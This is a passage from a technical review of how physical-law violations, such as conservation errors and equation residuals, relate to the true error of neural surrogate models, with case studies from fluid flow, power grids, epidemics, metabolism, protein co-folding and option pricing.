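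Most other checks detect no violation. The total stays at zero and the energy ∫*û*² d*x* stays at π. Shifting the starting wave shifts the prediction by the same amount. A limit on signal speed would catch this simulator but miss one that moves patterns at speed 0.95.

The conservation checks fail to notice the residual because they see only part of it. For this equation,

d/d*t* ∫*û* d*x* = ∫*r* d*x* and d/d*t* ½∫*û*² d*x* = ∫*ûr* d*x*.

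The first integral is zero because a cosine averages to zero over the ring. The second is zero because the residual is a cosine and the prediction is a sine, and their product also averages to zero.

### What each test can pin down

A predicted field on a 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 values, and fixing their total leaves 4,095 free. A symmetry relates the outputs for two inputs, so the prediction for one can be anything as long as the other matches it, except when an input is its own mirror image. The full residual gives one equation for every unknown value, but the initial and boundary conditions are still needed to determine the solution. For example, if the true wave is sin(*x* − *t*), the prediction sin(*x* − *t* − 1) has zero residual everywhere, but its error is 96% at all times because it started in the wrong place.

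| Test | What it constrains | Result for the wrong-speed wave |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass or energy | One number per prediction | No violation |
| Shift symmetry | Pairs of predictions | No violation |
| Residual alone | Every value, but any solution of the equation passes | 5% |
| Residual with initial and boundary conditions | The whole solution, if there is only one | 5%, which limits the error at *t* = 20 to 100% |

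Unlike the residual, a check on a conserved total measures the true error in that total without a stability constant, because the tester knows the correct value.

### When the correct solution has a residual

The bounds above assume that the correct solution has zero residual. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, examine a case where it does not. Their networks predict steady turbulent air flow around wing sections, and a program calculates the residual on a 128 × 128 grid. This grid is too coarse for the thin layer of slow air along the wing, and the program omits one term of the equations. The correct flow therefore has a nonzero residual *r*\*, its floor. A prediction with a small error *e* has the residual

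*R*(*û*) ≈ *r*\* + *Le*,

where *L* is the derivative of the residual at the correct flow. From this, they prove a residual-floor theorem with several consequences:

- The correct flow does not have the lowest residual. A uniform flow, which passes straight through the wing, has a residual of exactly zero because all its derivatives are zero.
- In the linear approximation, the nearest field with the lowest residual differs from the correct one by −*L*<sup>+</sup>*r*\*, where *L*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when *L* has none. The difference is at most ‖*r*\*‖/*σ*, where *σ* is the smallest nonzero singular value of *L*, meaning the least by which *L* scales any error it can detect.
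- For some errors, a step that lowers the residual increases the error.

If the prediction is a single number, with *r*\* = 0.1 and *L* = 0.5, the correct answer has a residual of 0.1, and an answer that is too low by 0.2 has a residual of zero. Changing the error from −0.1 to −0.2 doubles its size but lowers the residual from 0.05 to zero.

The floor was above zero in all 200 test cases and averaged 0.192. One network's predictions had a lower residual than the correct flow in 160 of those cases. Jabbary and Ghanavati also added a penalty for air that moves at the wing's surface, but the uniform flow (0.073) still scored better than the correct flow (0.187). On such a coarse grid, even the correct flow seems to move at the surface.

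Errors with *Le* = 0 produce no violation. One example is adding the same pressure everywhere, since the equations contain only pressure differences. Another is an error in part of the eddy viscosity, which represents mixing by turbulence. The network predicts four values per cell and the program checks three equations per cell, so there is at least one independent undetectable error pattern for every cell of fluid.

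When the error is large, *Le* outweighs the floor, and the residual can still rank predictions by error, as their experiments confirm. For the detectable part of a small error, a weaker bound holds:

‖*e*‖ ≤ (‖*R*(*û*)‖ + ‖*r*\*‖)/*σ*.

This limit never falls below ‖*r*\*‖/*σ*, however small the measured residual. Raising the tolerance above the floor ‖*r*\*‖ prevents false alarms, but wrong predictions with residuals below the floor still go undetected. Calculating the residual with the solver's own method on its own mesh would remove most of the floor. The pressure offset would still go undetected unless a boundary condition fixed the pressure.

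### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system *ω* is positive, so the bound soon becomes useless. Duraisamy puts the growth rate of small errors in atmospheric models at 0.2 to 0.4 per day. At 0.3 per day, a starting error of one part in a million reaches the size of the weather's natural variation in about 46 days. Making the starting error ten times smaller adds only about eight days. Even a perfect simulator would diverge from the real weather in this way from the same starting error, so pointwise error also stops being a fair test. *Data-Driven Performance Measures using Global Properties of Attractors for Black-Box Surrogate Models* (2025) concludes that mean squared error cannot establish whether a model has captured such a system.

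Over long periods, the worse model even has the lower pointwise error. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the temperature at some place. A sound simulator eventually predicts a realistic state that is unrelated to the real one, and two such states typically differ by √2 *s*, or about 1.41*s*. A simulator that always predicts the long-term average has a typical error of only *s*. Duraisamy notes that a network trained on mean squared error also learns an average, that of all the detailed states that fit its coarse input.

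Only some checks can detect that a simulator has predicted the average of many possible flows. The average of divergence-free flows is also divergence-free and has the right total mass, because those constraints are linear. But its kinetic energy is too low, and it does not satisfy the nonlinear equation of motion. A search in a chaotic system should therefore score the energy budget or the full residual of the equation of motion.

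Researchers also change how they compare predictions with the correct solution. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) measures how long the error stays below a threshold, called the valid prediction time, and multiplies it by the system's error growth rate. For longer runs, *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes comparing statistics, such as how often the system visits each region of its state space and how fast nearby trajectories separate. The networks that damped the chaos in Shikhman's tests would probably fail such a comparison. Duraisamy cautions that a model with the right statistics may still be unable to forecast the next state.

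To choose between these criteria, a tester can run the solver twice from slightly different starting states. If the two runs end up as far apart as the network's prediction is from the solver's, the pointwise error is not evidence against the network. For the wave equation above, the two runs would stay close forever, so the full 96% error is evidence against the network.

### The smallest error that a violation proves

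A violation sets a lower limit on the error, even in a chaotic system, because the correct solution obeys the law. If the predicted total mass is wrong by 2%, the absolute errors in all the cells add up to at least 2% of the correct total. If a prediction breaks a mirror symmetry by *v*, its errors on the original and mirrored inputs add up to at least *v*, so at least one of them is *v*/2 or more.

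For a linear equation with operator *A*, the residual *r* and the error *e* satisfy ‖*r*‖ ≤ ‖*A*‖ ‖*e*‖, so the error is at least ‖*r*‖/‖*A*‖. This lower bound is weak on a fine grid because the derivatives in *A* make ‖*A*‖ very large, and a tiny ripple in the prediction can cause a large residual.

A real violation shows that the model does not obey the law, and often gives a lower limit on the model's error. When the violation is zero, that limit is also zero, so the model could still be wrong. For example, a predicted wave that travels at the wrong speed can still conserve mass and energy and respect shift symmetry.

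## How well violations track true error in experiments

A real violation proves that a prediction contains some error, but users often need more than that. An engineer with 1,000 predictions and little solver time needs a score that ranks them roughly by error, so that the solver can recompute the worst. A search for the worst input needs a score that still rises with the error on inputs unlike the test cases. A certificate of accuracy needs an upper bound on the error. A score that works for one purpose can fail for another. Several groups have measured violations and true errors on the same predictions and found correlations from about zero to 0.85.

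### Shock waves in copper

In *Using Conservation Laws to Infer Deep Learning Model Accuracy of Richtmyer-Meshkov Instabilities* (2022), Jekel, Sterbentz and colleagues simulated a copper block hitting a copper target at 2 kilometres per second. The target has a wavy surface, and the shock makes the waves grow into jets. They ran 1,626 simulations with waves of different height, spacing and offset, then trained networks to predict the density and two velocity components at any moment in the first seven microseconds. A simulation takes half an hour, and a prediction takes 7 milliseconds.

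On the tenth of the simulations that they had kept out of training, they compared the average error with three physical checks:

| Check | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Continuity equation, ∂*ρ*/∂*t* + ∇·(*ρ***u**) = 0 | 0.08 |
| Total mass: variance over 51 moments | about 0.2 |
| Total momentum: variance over 51 moments | about 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in error. If each of the roughly 160 test simulations counts as one point, a correlation of 0.08 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.2 runs from about 0.05 to 0.34.

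Problems with the checks may partly explain this result. The density jumps at the edge of the metal, and finite differences across a jump give large values even for a correct field. The continuity check may therefore depend more on the length and shape of the edge than on the network's mistakes. The printed momentum formula also sums the divergence of *ρ***u** instead of *ρ***u** itself. By the continuity equation, that sum is the rate at which mass leaves the grid, so if the program followed the formula, the momentum check was a second mass check.

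### Air flow around wing sections

Jabbary and Ghanavati found much higher correlations between error and the residual of the full equations for steady turbulent flow. They trained several networks on 800 simulated flows around wing sections, then compared the average residual with the error on each of 200 others. The table gives rank correlations, which depend only on how the cases are ordered by residual and by error.

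| Network and test | Rank correlation between residual and error |
|---|---|
| Fourier-type network on a grid, trained with a residual penalty | 0.40 |
| The same design without the penalty | 0.61 |
| Transolver, an attention-based network | 0.61 |
| MeshGraphNets design | 0.85 |
| Grid network with the penalty, unfamiliar wing angles | 0.31 |
| Grid network with the penalty, unfamiliar Reynolds numbers | 0.75 |
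| Fourier neural operator, slow flow around blunt bodies, larger than in training | 0.77 |

The residual was also good at picking out the worst predictions. When the predictions of five Transolver networks were averaged, a random case from the worst tenth had a larger residual than a random case from the rest 87% of the time. This probability, called the AUROC, is 50% for an uninformative score. Disagreement among the five networks had an AUROC of 89%, and combining it with the residual gave 91%.

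If a user sends the 10% of cases with the largest residuals to a solver, the average error of the rest falls by 67% as much as it would if the user chose cases by their true errors. Choosing by the combined score raises this to 91%. The absolute reduction is small, from an average error of 0.40% to 0.35%, because the worst cases were not very bad. But the residual check takes only about 1 millisecond per case, compared with almost 4 seconds for the prediction and its correction, while the disagreement score requires running five networks.

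The residual is much less useful for locating the error within a field. The rank correlation between residual and error across individual cells was about 0.2, and averaging over blocks of 16 × 16 cells raised it to 0.32. The program also sets the residual to zero in the cells next to the wing, where errors in fast flows tend to concentrate.

### Why the correlations differ

The violation for a case can be written as *v* = *g* · *e*, where *e* is the error and the gain *g* measures how strongly the check responds to that particular error. Suppose that *g* and *e* vary independently from case to case, and that their logarithms have standard deviations *s<sub>g</sub>* and *s<sub>e</sub>*. The correlation between ln *v* and ln *e* is then

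*s<sub>e</sub>* / √(*s<sub>e</sub>*² + *s<sub>g</sub>*²).

If *s<sub>g</sub>* is 0.5, the gain is usually within a factor of 1.6 of its typical value. The correlation is then 0.20 when the errors differ by about 10% (*s<sub>e</sub>* = 0.1), 0.71 when *s<sub>e</sub>* is 0.5, and 0.89 when it is 1. The same check can therefore track true error poorly on one test set and well on another. Jabbary and Ghanavati partly attribute the MeshGraphNets result to this, since that network's errors varied widely. The copper simulations differed in only three numbers, so their errors may have been too similar to rank.

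The size of the violation that a given error produces depends on the error's direction, as power grids illustrate. Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, tested four networks that predict the voltage magnitude and phase angle at 2,224 connection points of the British grid. The violation is the mismatch between the power that should enter the grid at each point and the power that the predicted voltages imply.

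The power flowing along a line is roughly the difference between the phase angles at its ends divided by the line's reactance. Suppose the reactance is 0.01 per unit on a 100-megawatt base. If both predicted angles are 0.01 radians too high, the predicted flow is still correct. If one is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, the flow is wrong by 200 megawatts, even though the angle errors are the same size.

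Kim and colleagues measured this effect on the whole grid. They identified the 16 main patterns of variation in the magnitudes across the training solutions, and another 16 for the angles. They then compared random errors that follow these patterns with random errors that do not. Per unit of error, errors that did not follow the patterns caused a mismatch 1,563 times as large at the median. For the networks' actual errors, the ratio of the median mismatches per unit of error ranged from about 5 to 576.

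The violation can therefore rank models in the wrong order. A baseline that always predicts each point's average training voltage had a mean mismatch of 0.12 units, while three of the four networks had larger mismatches of 0.27, 0.32 and 1.30. Yet the baseline's angles were wrong by 6.8 degrees on average, and those three networks' angles by only 1.1 to 2.7. The baseline has a low mismatch because it is a smooth average of valid solutions, much like the uniform flow that has zero residual around a wing.

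A correlation between residual and error can also come from a shared cause. In *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling*, Romor, Schussnig and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to predict blood flow in the aorta for 100 test shapes, with errors between 1% and 20%. The residual and the error were largest in the same cases. The correct flow in those cases was also the hardest to rebuild from the 1,000 main patterns in the training data, a measure that does not involve the networks. The hardest shapes were those in which the descending aorta narrows.

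The residual may thus partly identify difficult inputs instead of mistakes. A tester with solver runs can test this by also calculating the residual of the correct solutions. If that residual ranks the network's errors just as well, the residual check is responding to the input and would flag the same cases even with a perfect network.

### Lowering the violation without lowering the error

Even when the residual ranks one model's predictions well, reducing it does not necessarily improve them. When Jekel and colleagues added the continuity equation to the training error, the violation fell more than a hundredfold. The error on test simulations did not improve:

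| Weight of the continuity penalty | Average test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00558 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00554 |
| 0.001 | 0.00575 |
| 0.01 | 0.00593 |
| 0.1 | 0.00621 |

The best penalty weight reduced the error by less than 1%, and the largest raised it by 11%. With an even larger weight, the network could satisfy the continuity equation by predicting zero density and zero velocity everywhere. Continuity is only one equation for three unknown fields, so many wrong flows satisfy it. Without any penalty, the violation fell for about the first 150 of the 500 passes through the data, then rose while the errors in density and velocity continued to fall.

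Training the grid network for wing sections with a residual penalty had mixed effects. The average squared error in the horizontal velocity was 3.48 with the penalty and 2.00 without it, and the pressure error in the surrounding air was also higher. But the penalty halved the squared error in the pressure on the wing's surface, which matters for lift. The penalty also weakened the rank correlation between the residual and the true error, from 0.61 to 0.40, plausibly because training with it lowers the residual even where it does not correct the prediction.

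Jabbary and Ghanavati then trained a second network to correct the first one's predictions, using solved cases as targets. The corrector works in repeated steps. The table shows one trained model's results as the number of steps increased.

| Correction steps | Residual | Squared error, horizontal velocity | Rank correlation across cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 3.92 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.46 | 0.64 |
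| 3 | 0.54 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.62 | 2.58 | 0.71 |

The residual rose more than fivefold while the error fell by a third, so choosing the version with the lowest residual would have meant keeping the least accurate one. Yet the residual ranked cases by error more accurately within the better versions. A residual can therefore rank one model's predictions by error even when it can't show which of two models is more accurate.

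The researchers conclude from this table that minimizing the residual fails as a way to correct predictions. But their corrector learned to match correct flows and did not minimize the residual, so the table only shows that the error can fall while the residual rises. Their residual-floor theorem is the stronger argument, because the correct flow does not have the smallest residual on this grid.

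They also tested a rule that accepts a correction if it does not raise the residual, and otherwise halves the step and tries again. The rule accepted some step in 99.8% of 600 cases, and the accepted step reduced the true error in 89% of them, typically by 6%. The corrector had learned the direction of these steps from solved cases, so the residual may have contributed little to the improvement. The corrector did as well or slightly better in all five repetitions when the researchers set its residual inputs to zero.

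Romor and colleagues reduced the error by minimizing a residual. They froze their best network and trained a small one to correct it, with the residual as the only training signal. After ten passes through the data, the error on test shapes was lower than the purely data-driven alternative reached after 100. Their networks predict only the velocity at a single moment, so the researchers took the pressure and the rate of change from the solver's solution. As a result, their residual is exactly zero at the correct flow and has no floor, unlike the wing residual. However, calculating it for a new patient requires running the solver first.

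### Choosing new training cases

A developer with a limited number of solver runs may use them on the inputs with the largest violations. Polanska, Gopakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning*, using Fourier neural operators on Burgers' equation and two-dimensional compressible flow. Their method predicts a full rollout for each candidate input, averages the absolute residual over space and time, and favors candidates with high averages. The solver then runs on the selected candidates, and the network trains on the results. For the same number of solver runs, this gave a lower error than random selection on both equations. It also matched the best method in an existing benchmark, which chooses varied inputs without using the physics.

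Raw residuals were not comparable between candidates with different coefficients. A constant residual builds up to an error inversely proportional to the damping rate. In Burgers' equation, a wave's damping rate is proportional to the viscosity, which ranged from 0.1 to 1 in this study, so the same residual can produce errors that differ tenfold. Polanska and colleagues therefore divided each candidate's residual by the residual of the solver's own solution for the training case with the most similar coefficients. They caution that this may not work over wide ranges of coefficients.

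In the aorta study, choosing by residual made the networks worse. Starting from 100 training shapes, Romor and colleagues added 100 more, selected by different rules from a large pool of solved cases:

| Rule for choosing 100 new shapes | Change in average velocity error |
|---|---|
| Random | about 1 percentage point lower |
| Largest true error | 3.6 points higher |
| Largest residual, relative to the solver's | 5.9 points higher |

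Even perfect knowledge of the error would not have helped here, because the shapes with the largest errors were unusual and made up half of the enlarged training set. Choosing shapes by the divergence of the predicted velocity, the only physical score in the comparison that needs no solver run, also increased the error. When the researchers started from 2,000 shapes and added three batches of 100, the error changed by less than 0.1 percentage points under every rule. The residual was the only rule that increased the error after every batch. By the third batch, the best rule had reduced the error by 0.06 points. It fitted a statistical model to the errors and spread the new cases along the changes in shape that affected the errors most. Random selection reduced the error by about 0.01 points.

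The two studies used different residuals and different equations, so comparing them does not isolate a single cause. One likely difference is how varied the chosen cases were. Polanska and colleagues also tested adding random noise to the scores before choosing, which keeps a batch from consisting only of extreme cases, and they drew their candidates from narrower ranges of conditions. How well a score ranks errors is therefore a separate question from how well the chosen cases train a network.

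### Finding the worst input

Searching for inputs with large errors requires a score that tracks error more closely than ranking does. Suppose the logarithms of the violation and the error are jointly normal with correlation *r*, and a search tries 6,000 random inputs and returns the one with the largest violation. The logarithm of that violation is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above its mean, so the expected logarithm of the error is 3.7*r* standard deviations above its own mean. With *r* = 0.2, this is 0.7 standard deviations, higher than for about 77% of random inputs. With *r* = 0.6, it is 2.2, higher than for almost 99%. A correlation like the one for wing sections would make the search useful, though the returned input would usually not be the one with the largest error.

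This calculation applies only to random inputs like the test cases. A gradient search tends to find errors with a high gain, which in the power-grid study can be a thousand times smaller than other errors with the same mismatch. A correlation measured on a test set therefore can't be relied on to predict the size of the errors that the search finds.

Sun searched for the permeability maps with the largest residual on the Darcy flow problem described earlier, then measured the true error at the maps found. The solver-referenced search is shown for comparison. All figures are averages over 20 maps.

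| Cells the search may switch | True error after residual-guided search | True error after solver-referenced search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0245 | 0.0307 |
| 250 | 0.0245 | 0.0403 |
| 437 | 0.0244 | 0.0500 |
| 875 | 0.0245 | 0.0771 |

The residual-guided search did not benefit from a larger budget, and its spread across the 20 maps stayed at about 0.007 throughout. Such constant figures would be surprising if the search had switched up to 875 cells, so it may have returned maps very close to the ones it started from. In that case, the result shows only that the residual gave this search no useful direction, not that maps with large residuals have small errors. To tell whether the problem is the residual or the search method, a tester should record for every search the error on the original input, how many values changed, and whether the residual increased. The problem is the residual if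 it rose and the error did not, and may be the search method if neither rose.

Sun also retrained the Darcy networks on the inputs from each search and then attacked them again. The increase in squared error that a new attack could cause fell by 59% after training on inputs found with the residual and by 82% after training on those found with the solver score. It fell by 62% after training on randomly changed maps that kept the answers for the original maps. Using the residual to choose training maps therefore seems to have been no better than changing maps at random.

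### What calibration certifies

The conformal method of Gopakumar and colleagues, described earlier, can guarantee that a new prediction's residual stays within a limit with a set probability, such as 90%. The guarantee doesn't cover the error, and Jabbary and Ghanavati point out that translating residuals into errors remains an open problem.

For a linear equation with a known stability constant, such as the heated rod equation, the user can bound the error of a new prediction directly from its residual, without using probabilities. Calibration then adds only whether that residual is unusually large or small for this network. For most nonlinear problems, nobody knows the constant, and a prediction with a typical residual may still have a large error.

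Jabbary and Ghanavati calibrate their error bands on the true error, which requires solved cases, and do not use the residual. They divide the error in each value of the predicted field by *σ*, the disagreement among five networks, and choose a factor *q* that exceeds 90% of these ratios in 100 calibration cases. The band for a new prediction is the predicted value plus or minus *qσ*. For pressure, *q* was 2.35, and the band contained the correct value 91.5% of the time in 100 other cases.

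A band can have correct coverage without being informative. When the researchers replaced the five networks with one network whose connections they switched off at random, *σ* was almost zero everywhere and *q* was about 1.6 billion. The band still covered 90% of the values, but its width hardly varied, so it did not indicate which predictions were worse.

The 90% is also an average over all cells and cases. If ten of 100 predictions were wrong in every cell and the other 90 were right everywhere, the coverage would still be 90%. A guarantee for each whole prediction needs the whole-field calibration described earlier.

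The guarantee holds only for the model that was calibrated. In a small test with 15 calibration cases, the team applied the band for the original predictions to the corrected ones. Coverage for pressure fell from 86% to 78%, and recalculating *q* raised it only to 83%. A developer who retrains a model on the results of a search therefore needs to calibrate it again. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs unlike the calibration cases, such as those from a search. One network's coverage stayed between 90% and 94% on unfamiliar wing angles and Reynolds numbers, but only because *σ* happened to grow with the error.

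### Violations that accumulate in use

A small violation can matter even when it is a poor guide to the error in a single prediction. Prehn and Jung (2026), in *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures*, trained networks to predict how a fine grating splits light into several beams. The grating absorbs nothing, so the outgoing beams must together carry exactly as much energy as the incoming light. An ordinary network and one whose output was constrained to satisfy this law had similar mean squared errors, between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, but the ordinary network broke energy conservation by about 1% and the constrained one by about 0.0001%.

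The 1% is a problem because designers chain these networks together. In augmented-reality glasses, light meets many gratings on its way to the eye, and the simulation multiplies their effects. If each grating adds 1% too much energy, the simulated light is 64% too bright after 50. Prehn and Jung also warn that an optimizer may favour such gratings because they seem to create light. Their own optimization, with 40,000 grating regions and about five million predictions per step, used the constrained network.

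Simulations of molecules have the same weakness. True forces between atoms are the slope of an energy, so they do no net work when the atoms move around and return to where they started. Some neural potentials predict the forces directly, without calculating an energy first, and nothing then ensures this property. Take a particle held by a spring of stiffness *k* that moves in a circle of radius *r*. Its total energy is *kr*². Suppose the network adds a sideways force of *εkr* in the direction of motion. Over one circle this force does the work

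*εkr* · 2π*r* = 2π*ε* · *kr*²,

so the energy grows by a fraction 2π*ε* per circle. With a force error of 0.1%, the energy doubles about every 110 circles. An atomic vibration that takes 10 femtoseconds completes these in about a picosecond, and simulations often run a thousand times longer. In a real molecule, the error would vary from place to place and partly cancel, so the heating would usually be slower.

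An equally large error along the spring is far less harmful. It makes the spring 0.1% too stiff, which shifts the frequency by 0.05% and leaves the energy bounded forever. Both errors give the same average force error, but checking the derivatives distinguishes them. For forces that come from an energy, ∂*F<sub>i</sub>*/∂*x<sub>j</sub>* = ∂*F<sub>j</sub>*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* for every pair of coordinates. A search can look for the arrangement of atoms where the two sides differ most, using only the network.

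Turning a molecule in empty space does not change its energy, but a network without built-in rotational symmetry may predict slightly different energies for different orientations. If they differ by 0.1 kilocalories per mole, the favoured orientation is about 1.2 times as likely as the least favoured one at room temperature, since e<sup>0.1/0.6</sup> ≈ 1.18. If they differ by 3 kilocalories per mole, it is about 150 times as likely, and a simulation would show molecules lining up with the coordinate axes. An error of 3 kilocalories per mole that is the same for every arrangement of the atoms would not affect the motion, because forces depend only on differences in energy.

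## Models of biological, economic and social systems

Cells, markets and crowds have no known governing equations, so a tester cannot calculate residuals for models of them. Some rules still apply to these systems, but they vary greatly in strength.

| Kind of rule | Example | What a violation proves |
|---|---|---|
| True by definition | The groups in an epidemic model add up to the population | The model or its code is wrong |
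| Physical limit | A cell cannot make energy without food | The model is wrong |
| True under stated assumptions | Option prices offer no free profit | The model is wrong or an assumption fails |
| Observed regularity | Unemployment falls when inflation rises | Perhaps nothing, because people may have changed their behaviour |

### Totals that must add up

A simple epidemic model sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. If nobody is born, dies, arrives or leaves, the three groups always add up to the same total. Economic accounts must also balance, because every payment is someone else's receipt. If a model of a country without foreign trade predicts that households save 30, firms borrow 10 and the government borrows 25, then 5 of the borrowing has no lender.

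*Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) reports a large violation in Covasim, a conventional program that simulates individual people and informed COVID-19 policy in several countries. The researchers compared 30 runs in which anyone could get a vaccine with 30 in which older people had priority, each with 50,000 simulated people. Giving older people priority should not have increased the number vaccinated, but that number rose by about 483,500, or 9.7 times the population. The developers fixed the bug within about two months. Their change log suggests that one step of the program had been erasing vaccination records, so the program probably vaccinated the same people repeatedly.

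The researchers used 240 runs for four comparisons of this kind. Checking that the number of people vaccinated did not exceed the population would have exposed the bug in one run. Two comparisons passed despite the bug because infections rose as expected and the maximum number of doses per person stayed the same.

Identities leave most of a prediction free, as conservation laws do. A model in which nobody ever catches the disease still has the right population. Testers therefore add rough expectations, which are easier to get wrong. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (2026) includes a checklist for runs with *R*<sub>0</sub> = 2.5, where *R*<sub>0</sub> is the number of people whom each infected person infects at the start. It expects 85% to 90% of the population to catch the disease and gives 1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub> as the scale. But that formula gives 60%, the share of immune people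 at which the epidemic stops growing. The share infected by the end, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e<sup>−*R*<sub>0</sub>*z*</sup>,

which gives 89%. A program that applied the first formula literally would reject a correct run. The second formula assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that nobody starts avoiding other people when the disease spreads.

### Energy from nothing in a model cell

A genome-scale metabolic model lists the chemical reactions that a cell's genes make possible and predicts how fast each one runs. Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues examined such models in *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks* (2017) and found that many could charge ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, without any nutrients. For example, one reaction might turn substance A into B and charge an ATP molecule, while another turns B back into A. If the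 model lets both run freely, the loop can charge ATP without limit.

*A systematic evaluation of Mycobacterium tuberculosis Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks* sets out the search. The tester adds a reaction that uses up ATP at rate *v<sub>d</sub>*, blocks all exchange with the surroundings, and solves

maximize *v<sub>d</sub>* subject to *Sv* = 0 and the limits on each rate,

where *v* lists all the reaction rates and the matrix *S* records what each reaction consumes and produces. The condition *Sv* = 0 means that no substance builds up or runs out. The answer should be zero. The problem is linear, so standard software finds the true maximum, and a result of zero proves that the model has no such loop for ATP.

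Fritzemeier and colleagues found these energy-generating loops in more than 85% of models without extensive manual correction, but rarely in carefully corrected ones. *An enormous potential for niche construction through bacterial cross-feeding* reports that removing the loops can cut the predicted production of new cell material by about 25%. The usual way to remove a loop is to let one of its reactions run in only one direction. This can make a truly reversible reaction irreversible in the model, according to *MCC*, which describes a model of a skin bacterium checked for 15 energy carriers. A model that is missing important reactions can also pass the test for loops, since a model with no reactions has no loops.

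### Changing a protein's binding site

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule attached to it. Physics governs how the two fit together, but calculating this exactly takes far too much computation, so testers rely on chemical knowledge.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether models still predict that a ligand sits in its binding site after the site is changed to no longer suit it. They gave four models the human protein CDK2, which binds the ligand ATP, and changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. In one version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket. In a third, they replaced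 each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

All four models still placed the ATP in the pocket after the glycine change. After the other two changes, they kept it in or near the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. The researchers then made the same three kinds of change to 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each kind of change, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

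They checked their expectations for CDK2 with a physics simulation that estimates how likely the ligand is to be bound:

| Version of CDK2 | Probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 |
| Glycine | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Unlike amino acids | 0.00 |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models because the simulated ATP often stayed too. The other two changes are much stronger evidence. Expectations also need checking in a second experiment, in which the researchers added methyl groups to glucose, which should weaken its binding to another protein. One model, Chai-1, moved the glucose away after the first methyl group, and the researchers describe this as the expected response. But in their simulation, the glucose still had a 0.81 probability of being bound after the first group, and this fell to 0.06 only after the second.

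A likely cause of the failures is that these models also use the sequences and known structures of related proteins. Changing 11 amino acids barely affects which relatives a database search returns, so most of the input stays the same.

*On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) tested the expectation that minor changes to a protein's sequence should have minor effects on its structure. It describes a search for sets of five amino-acid changes that a standard similarity score rates as mild. The predicted structure moved by 1 to 50 ångströms, depending on the protein. This expectation is only approximate, since a few changes can sometimes disrupt a real protein.

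These violations refute the claim that the models place ligands by working out the forces in the pocket, but they do not show that the models are useless on natural proteins. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compares predictions with new crystal structures of one viral protein. Three co-folding models put 90% to 92% of 489 ligands in the right area, while a conventional docking program put 80% there.

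### Valid chemistry in the wrong place

Programs can also check a predicted complex for impossible chemistry. PoseBusters, for example, examines bond lengths, angles, the flatness of rings and overlaps between atoms.

*Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for faults of this kind. Co-folding models generate a structure by removing noise in about 200 steps, and the correction moves atoms slightly in each of the last 40. On 164 complexes, it raised the share of Boltz-2 predictions that passed the checks from 50% to 100%. The share of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, counting the best of five predictions, stayed at 62%, so about 38% were in the wrong place in structures that passed every check. The researchers warn that their checks cover only the kinds of fault that the correction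 repairs.

Failing the PoseBusters checks is also a poor guide to whether a ligand is misplaced. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, examined seven models, with 25 predictions for each complex. None of the 25 passed PoseBusters in 6.2% of all cases, and in a similar 5.5% of the cases where all 25 had the ligand in the right place.

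The checks also reject some correct structures. Ligands in real crystal structures fail PoseBusters 1.71% of the time, according to *SAFR*. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) describes accurate predictions that PoseBusters rejected because a ligand correctly sat close to a metal ion.

Agreement among repeated predictions was more informative than the model's confidence score. Broster and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 25 predicted ligand positions to its three nearest neighbours, capped it at 2 ångströms, and converted the average into an agreement score between 0 and 1. The model's top prediction was correct in 96% of cases in the highest-scoring tenth and 6% of cases in the lowest-scoring tenth. Choosing the prediction with the highest confidence score was right 60% of the time, compared with 59% for a random choice. But a model that put ATP back in the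 altered pocket all 25 times would also have an agreement score close to 1. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) describes a model that favoured positions resembling its training data over the correct one.

### Option prices without free profit

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. Suppose a model prices calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 at 12, 9 and 5. A trader could buy the first and the last and sell two of the middle one, and would receive 18 − 17 = 1 for doing so. On the final date the package pays up to 10 and never loses money. Option traders call this a butterfly arbitrage. To exclude it, the price must be a convex function of the strike:

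*C*(*K* − *h*) − 2*C*(*K*) + *C*(*K* + *h*) ≥ 0.

*Universal Diffusion Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) adds up violations of the no-arbitrage rule over a grid of strikes and expiry dates, and this total would also serve as a score for a search. The rule assumes that traders can buy and sell at the quoted prices. If trading costs more than the profit from a violation, nobody can collect that profit.

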